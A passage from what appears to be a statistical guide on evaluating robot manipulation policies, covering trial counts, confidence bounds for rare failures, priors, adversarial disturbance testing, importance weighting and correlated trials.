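Abuelsamen proposes testing in two stages. Forty trials of each type of disturbance are enough to rank the types roughly. Before claiming that a particular type does harm, the team should run 101 trials with it and 101 without, which is enough to detect a fall in success from 50% to 30%. With 40 trials in each group, the same fall would give a ratio of 0.6 between the two success rates, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.06, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The 101 comes from a calculation on that ratio, while the formula for the difference between two rates gives 91. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about twice as many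 trials. Abuelsamen has not tried the protocol on a robot, and takes its disturbances from tests with simple grippers.

Even the ranking is approximate. If two disturbances leave the robot with true success rates of 50% and 40%, 40 trials of each will fail to put them in the right order about one time in five. The lowest-ranked disturbance will also tend to look more harmful than it is. Suppose that all ten disturbances leave the robot with the same 70% success rate. After 40 trials of each, the lowest observed rate will be about 59% on average. The second stage therefore needs fresh trials. If the team adds the 40 screening trials to the new ones, the success rate will tend to look too low, because the team chose that disturbance partly due to bad luck in the screening trials.

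Testing all ten types for harm creates another problem. If none of them has any effect and each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one test declares harm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

This assumes that the ten tests are independent, which is not quite true if they all use the same undisturbed trials for comparison, but the chance of a false alarm is still far above 5%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. Each test must then meet a 0.5% threshold, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below about 5% whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold raises $z_a$ in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 2.81, so every group needs about 70% more trials.

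| Success rates compared | Trials per group, one test | Trials per group, ten tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% and 60% | 29 | 49 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 100 |
| 50% and 30% | 91 | 154 |
| 90% and 80% | 197 | 333 |
| 99% and 97% | 766 | 1,298 |

With ten disturbed groups and one undisturbed group, detecting a drop from 50% to 30% takes 154 trials per group, or 1,694 in total. In the earlier cost example, that comes to about $19,000 and 28 working days. The team can save about a quarter of this by making the undisturbed group larger and the others smaller, because all ten comparisons use the undisturbed group. About 325 undisturbed trials and 94 of each disturbance give the same power with 1,265 trials. The undisturbed trials are probably also the cheapest, since nobody has to stand by to push the robot.

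Not every careful study corrects for all of its comparisons. When the Toyota group compared three policies on a task, it corrected for the three pairwise comparisons but not for the number of tasks, because it judged that the resulting thresholds would be too strict. Its first set of hardware results covers eight combinations of task and condition, so the chance of falsely finding at least one difference between policies could be as high as about a third. The group acknowledges that it does not control this error across tasks, and it bases its main conclusion on the pooled results, which are less prone to it.

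A team that only wants to show that some disturbance can make the robot drop a cup needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one recorded drop proves it. The correction matters when the team claims that nudges raise the failure rate and nine other disturbances do not. For those nine, a non-significant result after 20 or 40 trials is weak evidence of safety. With 40 trials in each group and a 0.5% significance threshold, the test would miss a fall in success rate from 50% to 30% more than four times in five.

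## What do tens of trials say about rare failures?

A robot that drops the object in one out of ten nudge trials, on average, still has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a drop, so a clean record of that length would be only mildly surprising. An observed failure rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that the robot never fails, and testers need to ask how high the true rate could be.

### The rule of three

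Assume, as before, that every trial fails independently with the same probability $p$. One trial is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ trials in a row are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. This shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

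When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the equation becomes $np \approx -\ln 0.05 = 2.996$, and the bound is about $3/n$. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this *rule of three* among doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An established dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one. The old dye would itself have had a 78% chance of producing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record cannot show that the new dye is safer.

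Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. In shorter series, the rule slightly overstates the bound, as the table shows. The last three columns give the chance, $1-(1-p)^n$, that a test of $n$ trials will show at least one failure when the true failure rate is $p$.

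| Trials | 95% upper bound if none fails | $3/n$ | Chance of a failure at a true rate of 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

Fifty trials will probably reveal a failure that happens one time in 20, but will more often than not miss one that happens one time in 100. If five laboratories each ran 50 trials on a robot with a 1% failure rate, on average two would see a failure and three would see none.

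The best argument for disturbing the robot is that it makes failures common enough to see in tens of trials. If a well-chosen nudge raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 trials rises from 26% to 96%. This helps the tester find a weakness in few trials, but the 10% is not the failure rate an owner would experience.

Published bounds on failure rates aren't always comparable, because some are the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about $3.7/n$ after $n$ trials with no failures. For 20 such trials, that bound is 16.8%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 13.9%.

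### Planning a test around a clean result

A team can also start from the failure rate it wants to exclude and solve for the number of clean trials:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The hours below use the pace of 14.8 trials an hour from NVIDIA's conventional test, in which nobody disturbed the robot.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Robot-hours at 14.8 trials an hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
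| 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 202 |

At five minutes per adversarial trial, as assumed in the earlier cost example, these trials would take about 5, 25 and 250 hours. Testing for a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as long.

Lowering the required confidence reduces the number of trials but weakens the guarantee. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of self-driving cars, mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. Excluding a 1% failure rate at 50% confidence takes only 69 trials without a failure, but a robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has an even chance of passing. At 99% confidence, it takes 459 trials without a failure.

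A plan that allows no failures also often rejects good robots. Suppose a team requires 299 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1%. A robot that fails once in 200 trials, half the allowed rate, passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 passes 74% of the time. The team could support the same claim by running 473 trials with at most one failure, or 628 with at most two. With the 628-trial plan, the robot that fails once in 1,000 passes 97% of the time, but the one that fails once in 200 still passes only 39% of the time.

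The team has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it aims for 299 clean trials, sees one failure and carries on to 473, it has given the robot two chances to pass. A robot with a 1% failure rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### When one or two trials fail

Once a trial has failed, the bound comes from the exact method applied earlier to three failures in 20 trials, which is due to Clopper and Pearson. For $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the bound is the $p$ that solves

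$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

When $k=0$, this reduces to the zero-failure formula. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, gives the solution as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which a spreadsheet can compute. It certifies a policy for use only if this upper bound, not the observed rate, is below the target.

| Failures | 20 trials | 50 trials | 300 trials |
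|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13.9% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 28.3% | 12.1% | 2.1% |

In long series, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

*Copper-Policy* (2026) tested a robot on three household tasks, 50 times each, and reports an average score of 96.3%. The robot succeeded every time on one task, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 5.8%. It failed twice on another, where the bound is 12.1%. The true failure rate could still be 5% on both tasks.

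The remaining task, folding a towel, produced 44 full successes, one failure and five half successes, in which the towel had a visible crease or a corner left out. The bound on the failure rate is 9.1% if only the outright failure counts and 22.3% if the half successes also count as failures, so the definition of failure matters more here than any refinement of the statistics.

Many people instead calculate an interval with the normal approximation, which is the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. This works well when there are plenty of both successes and failures. With no failures, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. The approximation is also too optimistic with one failure in 50 trials, where it gives a one-sided upper bound of 5.3%, lower than the exact bound of 5.8% for no failures at all.

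The 95% interval from the normal approximation also misses the true failure rate far more than 5% of the time. A robot with a 2% failure rate has a 36% chance of no failures in 50 trials, and when that happens the interval shrinks to zero and excludes the true rate. Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures. Very few physical robot studies meet that condition, so most need the exact method. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) provides code for binomial bounds, written for robot teams that can run only a few rollouts.

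Even exact bounds can mislead when combined carelessly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three values makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a robot survives 30 trials of each of ten disturbances. The bound for each disturbance is 9.5%, and averaging the ten bounds also gives 9.5%. But the robot survived all 300 trials, so the bound on its average failure rate across the ten disturbances is 1.0%. Both figures are correct, but a team that quotes the lower one should add that any single disturbance could still cause a failure nearly one time in ten.

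### What earlier evidence can add

The bounds so far use only the trial results, but teams usually have other information too. A team that has built a robot, watched it for months and fixed its known faults has some reason to expect a low failure rate. In Bayesian statistics, the team expresses that expectation as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. The team then uses the results to update the prior to a *posterior*, the distribution after the test. The prior is usually a beta distribution, because the update is then simple addition. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ and $r$ of $n$ trials fail, the posterior is $\text{Beta}(a+r,\; b+n-r)$.

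The uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 20 trials without a failure, it gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 13.3%, close to the classical bound of 13.9%. That agreement depends on the prior. $\text{Beta}(0.5,0.5)$, another standard way to express ignorance, gives a bound of about 9% for the same trials. Winkler and colleagues show that shrinking both parameters further brings the bound arbitrarily close to zero. The choice among such priors barely affects the answer in most problems, but it can affect it a great deal when no failure has occurred.

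An informative prior makes the dependence easier to see, at least in one form. With $\text{Beta}(1,b)$, the 95% point after $n$ clean trials is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/(n+b)},$$

which is the classical bound for $n+b$ clean trials. The prior counts as $b$ clean trials. A team with 50 clean trials and a prior of $\text{Beta}(1,250)$ can announce a failure rate below 1%, the same result as 300 clean trials would support, but 250 of the 300 are a statement of belief.

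That belief may be well founded. If the same policy on the same arm withstood 250 of the same nudges last month, ignoring those trials would be wasteful. If the earlier trials were undisturbed, they provide little evidence about nudges. If the team has since retrained the policy, the relevance of the earlier trials depends on how much the retraining changed. A team might decide to count 250 old trials as 50 new ones, but it can't determine mathematically whether 50 is right.

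Other priors can be stronger than they look. In the dye example, Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old dye's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. They describe it as equivalent to having seen 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Without a prior, reaching that bound would take about 2,700 patients without a reaction.

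The prior's shape explains the improvement. Before any patient has received the new dye, the beta distribution that fits those two judgments, $\text{Beta}(0.042,\,27.96)$, already gives about a two-in-three chance that the risk is below one in a million. A doctor could sincerely hold both judgments and be astonished that they lead to this prior. The same could happen to a robot team that chose a prior by its average and its 95% point.

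Winkler and colleagues still have a good argument against relying on the upper bound alone. It is a cautious limit, and it can mislead when used as an estimate in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false alarm rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using the mean of a posterior based on expert advice gave about 5%. A higher false alarm rate makes the disorder look less likely, so the bound was not cautious for the patient. A robot owner who wants to know the expected cost of breakages also needs an average rate, which the upper bound will overstate.

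For a safety claim, though, the classical bound has the advantage that a team can lower it only by running more trials. A team that wants credit for earlier evidence can report both the bound and the posterior, along with the prior and the records it is based on. Readers who distrust the prior can then still use the bound.

### The limits on testing for very low rates

People are most tempted to rely on priors when the required failure rate is far too low for any test to verify. Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when airliners were switching to computerized flight controls, and their answers apply to any system that people test from the outside by watching for failures.

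Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to an average of about ten billion hours between failures. With one copy of the system on test, the expected wait for the first failure is over 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it is still 114 years, and one failure is too few to measure a rate well. Faster-than-real-time testing can make some slow systems practical to test, such as one that handles a single input a month but needs only a tenth of a second to test. It can't speed up trials of a real robot arm, because physical events such as a cup falling take the same time in every trial.

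*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a Bayesian analysis to show that, for an observer with almost no prior information, a failure-free period gives an even chance of another one just as long. Similarly, under a uniform prior on the probability of failure per trial, a robot that has completed 50 trials without failure has about an even chance of completing the next 50 without failure, and about a 5% chance of completing the next 1,000.

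Littlewood and Strigini then worked out how much an observer must already believe before the test. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the software has run for 1,000. In one of their examples, an observer who ends the test with exactly that even chance had to start with 46%, so a thousand hours of perfect operation added four percentage points. In their words, the observer must "initially believe" that the system meets the requirement. They accept that strong priors can be legitimate when they rest on scientific evidence, but object that evidence strong enough to support claims at this level rarely exists for a new design.

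Repairs make the problem worse. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in it is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This is a serious concern for learned policies, because retraining to fix one failure changes the whole policy. If a robot drops a cup in trial 280 and the team retrains it, the previous 279 failure-free trials tested the old policy. Counting them towards the 299 needed to claim a failure rate below 1% assumes that the retraining did no harm elsewhere.

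Multiplying the failure rates of two components can replace a long test only if their failures are independent. Suppose a policy drops the object in 1% of nudged trials, and a separate slip detector fails in 1% of trials. If the failures are independent, both will happen together about once in 10,000 trials, a rate that would take about 30,000 failure-free trials to confirm directly. But a hand that knocks the object loose may also block the detector's camera, and then the joint failure rate could be as high as 1%. Butler and Finelli make this argument about backup programs written by separate teams. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 such programs, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing by test that two components almost never fail together takes as many trials as testing the combined system.

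Even Butler and Finelli overstate the evidence in one example. They write that after a year with no joint failures, one can be confident that the rate is below about one a year. But a system with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of going a year without a joint failure. The 95% upper bound is about three a year.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to cars. In the United States, crashes kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles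 without an injury would be enough to show a comparable injury rate.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND study, along with models from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a normal approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the exact binomial formula, and it matters little for a calculation with 96 expected deaths. A better objection comes from *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list by one of the researchers behind a Bayesian reworking of the RAND problem. The post argues that nobody would put a car on the road without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much clean driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. But it also criticises continuing claims of great safety based on seriously inadequate evidence.

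Most robot tests are nowhere near these extremes. At the prices assumed earlier, a team can run enough trials in a working week to rule out a 1% chance of dropping a cup. Whether that is enough depends on how often the robot will face the situation. If it hands objects to people 1,000 times a day, a failure rate just under 1% still means nearly ten failures daily. That might be tolerable for dropped sponges, but the acceptable rate for crushed fingers is many thousands of times lower, too low to demonstrate by shoving the robot by hand. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that the software does not need to be that reliable, which for a robot might mean using a motor too weak to crush a finger. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

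### Two long unbroken runs

Some recent robots have completed far more than 50 trials in a row without a failure. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced its GEN-1 model, and The Robot Report listed the model's longest demonstrations. The table gives the failure rate each run would rule out if its length had been fixed in advance and its trials were independent.

| Task | Reported run without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
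|---|---:|---:|
| Packing blocks | over 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | over 200 | 1.5% |
| Folding boxes | over 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing phones | over 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% |

The block-packing run is strong evidence that the robot fails at packing those blocks less than 1% of the time, because a robot that failed 1% of the time would have less than one chance in ten million of packing 1,800 in a row. The T-shirt run is much weaker evidence, since a robot with a 1% failure rate would have a 42% chance of folding 86 in a row. Generalist puts GEN-1's average success rate at 99%, which is consistent with the T-shirt run, but the blocks must be easier than average, so the block-packing run isn't evidence of how well the robot folds shirts.

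These bounds also assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance, so they don't apply to the longest run of successes picked from a longer record. A robot that fails 1% of the time will fail about 100 times in 10,000 trials, but it will typically also have a run of about 500 successes. Anyone who saw only that run would calculate an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, which is below the true rate. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* announcement describes tasks done "hundreds of times in a row for hours", and a claim like this should be reported with the total number of attempts.

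A robot can also complete a task but make mistakes along the way. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked more than 23,000 simulated household rollouts against explicit safety rules, for faults such as spilling, tipping or colliding. Depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of the *successful* rollouts broke a rule. At those rates, 200 successes in a row could include 12 to 42 that broke a rule. If runs are scored only on whether the box got folded, the results put no upper bound on how often the arm hit something while folding it.

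*RL-100*, the system in which people tugged at a towel-folding robot, succeeded in all 1,000 trials across eight tasks. The longest run on a single task was 250 trials, which excludes a failure rate above 1.2% for that task. If the other 750 trials were split equally among the remaining seven tasks, the bound for each would be about 2.8%. Pooling all 1,000 trials gives a bound of 0.3%, but only on the average failure rate across the eight tasks, weighted by the number of trials of each.

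One of the robots also made orange juice for customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. The rule of three also works when $n$ is hours instead of trials, so the upper bound is about 0.43 failures an hour. This doesn't rule out an average of one failure every two and a half hours. But the run is evidence from real use, which the laboratory trials don't provide.

The robots succeeded about 96% of the time when people deliberately interfered with them. That is a failure rate of about 4%, more than three times the 1.2% upper bound from the longest clean run. The two figures are compatible because nobody interfered with the robot during the clean run.

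## Why is the failure count under attack not a failure rate in use?

The 4% failure rate of the RL-100 robots under interference depends on how the people in that laboratory chose to interfere. Harder pulls on the towel would probably have raised it, and gentler ones would have lowered it, with no change to the robot. An adversarial tester picks disturbances that seem likely to cause a failure and uses each result to choose the next, so the final count depends on the tester's choices as well as the robot.

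Testers can shift a result even when nobody is attacking. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets outside teams run their policies on shared robots. Three groups tested the same models on two tasks: the people who had recorded the training demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the models' developers. The developers got better results because, although they seemed to move the objects randomly between runs, they favoured positions where the robot had already done well. The newcomers' results were unstable because some happened to choose good positions and others bad ones. An adversarial tester does the reverse of what the developers did, deliberately searching for positions where the robot does badly.

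### Weighting trials by how often a condition occurs

Two testers can report different accuracies for the same system only because they tested different mixtures of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see 90.7%.

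Either tester can recover that figure by reweighting. Let $x$ be a condition, meaning a scene together with any disturbance, and let $f(x)$ be the chance that the robot fails in it. Let $d(x)$ be how often the condition occurs in use and $a(x)$ how often it occurs in the test. The failure rate in use is

$$P_{\text{use}} = \sum_x d(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x a(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{a(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test's own mixture, with each condition weighted by $d(x)/a(x)$. With $n$ trials, where $y_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

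$$\hat P_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d(x_i)}{a(x_i)}\,y_i.$$

The first tester saw 15 errors on dogs and 45 on cats. Dogs are 43% of the animals in use but only 10% of the test, so each dog error counts 4.3 times and each cat error 0.63 times. The weighted total is about 93 errors per 1,000, or 90.7% accuracy. The second tester's weights give the same answer.

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) describes it for robots, with a "nominal" distribution for the conditions of interest and an "importance" distribution designed to favour risky ones. A well-chosen importance distribution can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

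Reweighting the trials to match everyday use works badly when the test has few trials in the conditions that dominate that use. Suppose a tester pushes the arm in 39 of 40 trials and leaves it alone in the other, while in use somebody pushes it one time in 100. The undisturbed trial then has a weight of about 40, and each push has a weight of about 0.01. If the robot fails under 12 of the pushes, the estimated failure rate in use is 0.3% if it succeeds in the undisturbed trial and 99% if it fails.

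Weighting cannot correct for conditions the tester never tried, so the failure rate under attack isn't even a safe upper limit on the rate in use. Majumdar and colleagues studied a pick-and-place policy that was very sensitive to table height. A tester who repeatedly shoved that robot at one table might well record a lower failure rate than a customer with a table of slightly different height.

### What a free-form tester leaves unknown

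To apply the weights, a team needs to know $a(x)$, the chance that the tester would choose each condition. A computer can record that chance as it draws a disturbance. It can change the chances after every trial, as long as it records the new ones. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) searched for failures in learned agents by testing more often under conditions where related but weaker agents had failed, and used importance sampling to correct for the uneven selection.

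A tester who decides on the spot to jab the wrist from the left cannot say whether the chance of that choice was 5% or 30%. The team can't work it out from the record afterwards either, because shoves differ in direction, force, timing and point of contact. Forty shoves are practically 40 different conditions, each seen once. The tester's preferences also change with every failure. Without $a(x)$, the team can't calculate the weights, so it can't convert the 12 failures in a free-form session of 40 trials into a failure rate in use.

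The other half of the ratio is also hard to find. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls $d(x)$ the operational likelihood model and requires the user to supply it. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) states that in practice nobody can access the natural distribution directly, and uses an estimate instead. Still, a team can at least collect data on how people treat its robots, while no data can show what a tester might have done instead.

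A free-form session still shows that a failure exists and how many attempts the tester needed to find it. The number of attempts measures effort, and it is useful for comparing robots if the testers have similar skill and follow the same rules. However, a single search is a noisy measurement. If every attempt had a 10% chance of success, testers would need ten attempts on average, but one tester in ten would succeed on the first attempt.

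Even this figure can easily mislead when compared across studies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find that studies of language models often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. One robotics laboratory might score each shove separately, while another scores whether any of up to ten shoves broke the robot's grip. A shove that works 10% of the time would score 10% in the first laboratory and 65% in the second. Before anyone compares rates between studies, Chouldechova and colleagues want each study to define what counts as success, which mixture of goals the attacker pursues and what the attacker may do.

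### The same bump 40 times

A team can measure an ordinary failure rate if it fixes the disturbance in advance and repeats it. Suppose a swinging weight strikes the robot's forearm with the same force at the same point in every handover, and the robot drops the object in 12 of 40 trials. The failure rate under this disturbance is 30%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 17% to 47%.

To say what this means in use, the team also needs to know how often such bumps happen. Assume that it has reviewed recordings of 1,000 handovers, spread over several weeks, and found 20 comparable bumps. The estimated frequency is 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. Bumps should then cause failures in about

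$$0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.6\%$$

of handovers. Both factors are uncertain. For a product of two independent estimates, the squared relative errors add up. With $k$ events and an estimated rate $p$, the squared relative error is about $(1-p)/k$, so

$$\frac{1-0.30}{12} + \frac{1-0.02}{20} = 0.058 + 0.049 = 0.107.$$

The square root is 0.33. Because the estimate is a product, a logarithmic scale suits its 95% interval. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by $e^{1.96 \times 0.33} \approx 1.9$ gives an interval of 0.3% to 1.1% of handovers. A robot that makes 1,000 handovers a day would drop about six objects a day because of bumps, plausibly between three and eleven.

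Running 400 bumps instead of 40 would only narrow the range to about 0.4% to 0.95%, because the frequency of bumps would be as uncertain as before. Reviewing ten times as many recordings would help about as much and probably cost less. If the team has no recordings and guesses that bumps occur in 0.5% to 5% of handovers, the range becomes 0.08% to 2.3%, and most of that spread comes from the guess.

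The 0.6% also covers only handovers in which somebody bumps the arm. If the robot fails in 1% of the others, those failures add 0.98 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than the bumps do. If a team has only 50 undisturbed trials, all successful, its zero-failure bound for undisturbed handovers is 5.8%, far above the 0.6% from bumps.

The multiplication also assumes that bumps in use resemble the swinging weight's impacts and happen in scenes like the laboratory's. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues that, for cars, the conditions that trigger a failure are generally not independent of the traffic scenario, so a risk argument has to account for the link. A person who bumps a robot's arm is probably standing close to it, perhaps in front of its camera. If so, the robot may drop the object in more than 30% of real bumps.

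### When 60 trials are worth 21

The interval for the bump was calculated for 40 independent trials. Trials that share a tester, an object, a session or a robot tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval should be wider if the 40 trials shared any of these.

Suppose the trials fall into groups of $m$, and the outcomes of any two trials in the same group have a correlation $r$. Each trial's outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, and each trial also shares a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$ with the $m-1$ others in its group. Adding these up, the variance of the observed failure rate is

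$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr].$$

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent trials would give. That number is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

If three testers run 20 trials each and $r$ is 0.1, the 60 trials carry as much information as about 21 independent ones ($60/2.9$).

Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between testers. If the average failure rate is 30%, the rates that individual testers produce would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so one tester might well break the robot 15% of the time and another 45%. Differences that large seem believable when one tester is strong and inventive and another is timid. However, the 0.1 is an assumption, and a study with three testers has far too few to estimate it.

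| Testers | Trials each | Total trials | Effective sample size at $r = 0.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 21 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 32 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 43 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 28 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |

With three testers, the effective sample size cannot exceed $3/0.1 = 30$. In the earlier cost example, going from 300 trials to 3,000 cost about $29,000 more. If the same three people ran all of them, the extra 2,700 trials would add the equivalent of two trials for a claim about testers in general. Recruiting nine more testers for the original 60 trials would double the effective sample size, but would add the cost of training them.

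The same arithmetic applies to objects, sessions and robots. Sixty trials with three cups are weak evidence about cups in general if one of the three happens to be slippery. If the 40 bumps came from four afternoons of ten trials each and $r$ were again 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 21 independent trials, and the interval around 30% would be nearly 40% wider. Most studies use only one robot. If trials on the same robot have a correlation of 0.05, no number of trials on one robot can provide more evidence about its model line than 20 independent trials would.

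How much to widen the interval depends on what the team wants to claim. Someone who cares only about the robot that was tested doesn't need to widen it for differences between robots. If every tester tries both policies equally often, differences in how rough the testers are largely cancel out of the comparison.

When a rollout contains several attempts, those attempts form a group too. Arkhangelskiy's robot moved many items per run, and the items in a run shared a starting scene and camera view. Arkhangelskiy therefore calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing whole runs at random from the data and measuring how much the result varied. Drawing individual items would have made the intervals too narrow. A team can do the same with testers or sessions if it has more than a handful of them. Trials without resets add further dependence because each one starts where the last one ended.

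### Weeks that differed although nothing had changed

Some dependence comes from slow changes that nobody notices. Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, report a Google experiment on one of the company's simplest setups, in which a robot moved identical foam dice from one bin to another. Two robots ran about 33,000 trials over more than five months, with the same software and model throughout. The team compared earlier periods with a baseline from the last two weeks.

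Almost all of the 95% intervals should have included a difference of zero, but only one did. Anyone who thought each period had tested a new model would have concluded that the model from weeks 13 and 14 was the best and the one from weeks 9 and 10 the worst. Bose and Kuang mention bumped robots, wear, changing light and battery charge as things that can affect results. More trials in each period would have made the false differences look more certain, because the intervals would have narrowed around them.

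The team then randomly reassigned the same trials to the same number of groups, and every group's interval included zero. This reshuffling would have removed drift of any size. It shows how randomizing the order of trials from the start spreads good and bad weeks across all the groups. Other tasks gave similar results.

In a live test, a team gets this protection by interleaving the policies in a random, hidden order, as the Toyota group did. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) does the same so that changes in the light, the hardware or the operator's attention affect all the policies about equally. *DexSkin* (2025), on a touch-sensitive covering for robot fingers, applies the idea to a test in which the robot turns a pen upright, a person knocks it back once, and the robot has to turn it upright again. Software shuffles the policies and hides the order from the person.

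A tester will see whether a trial includes a push, but doesn't have to know while setting up the scene. Yakefu and colleagues propose a protocol for comparing models in which the tester prepares the scene before software picks the model. A team could also wait until the scene is ready to randomly choose "push" or "no push", so that the tester couldn't save awkward scenes for the pushes. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), evaluators regularly compared live camera images with the training data and corrected any change other than the intended disturbance.

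Interleaving makes a comparison fair, but both failure rates still depend on when the trials were run. If the robots performed worse than usual during the fortnight of testing, both rates will be too high, though the difference between them may be right. Bose and Kuang therefore recommend publishing performance relative to a baseline run at the same time. For an adversarial test, "pushes raised the failure rate by 20 points" is likely to be more reproducible than "the robot fails 30% of the time when pushed".

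### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A tester who has found six ways to make a robot fail will want to know how likely a seventh is. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and wonder how many species they have missed. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ trials, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next trial shows a new type is

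$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

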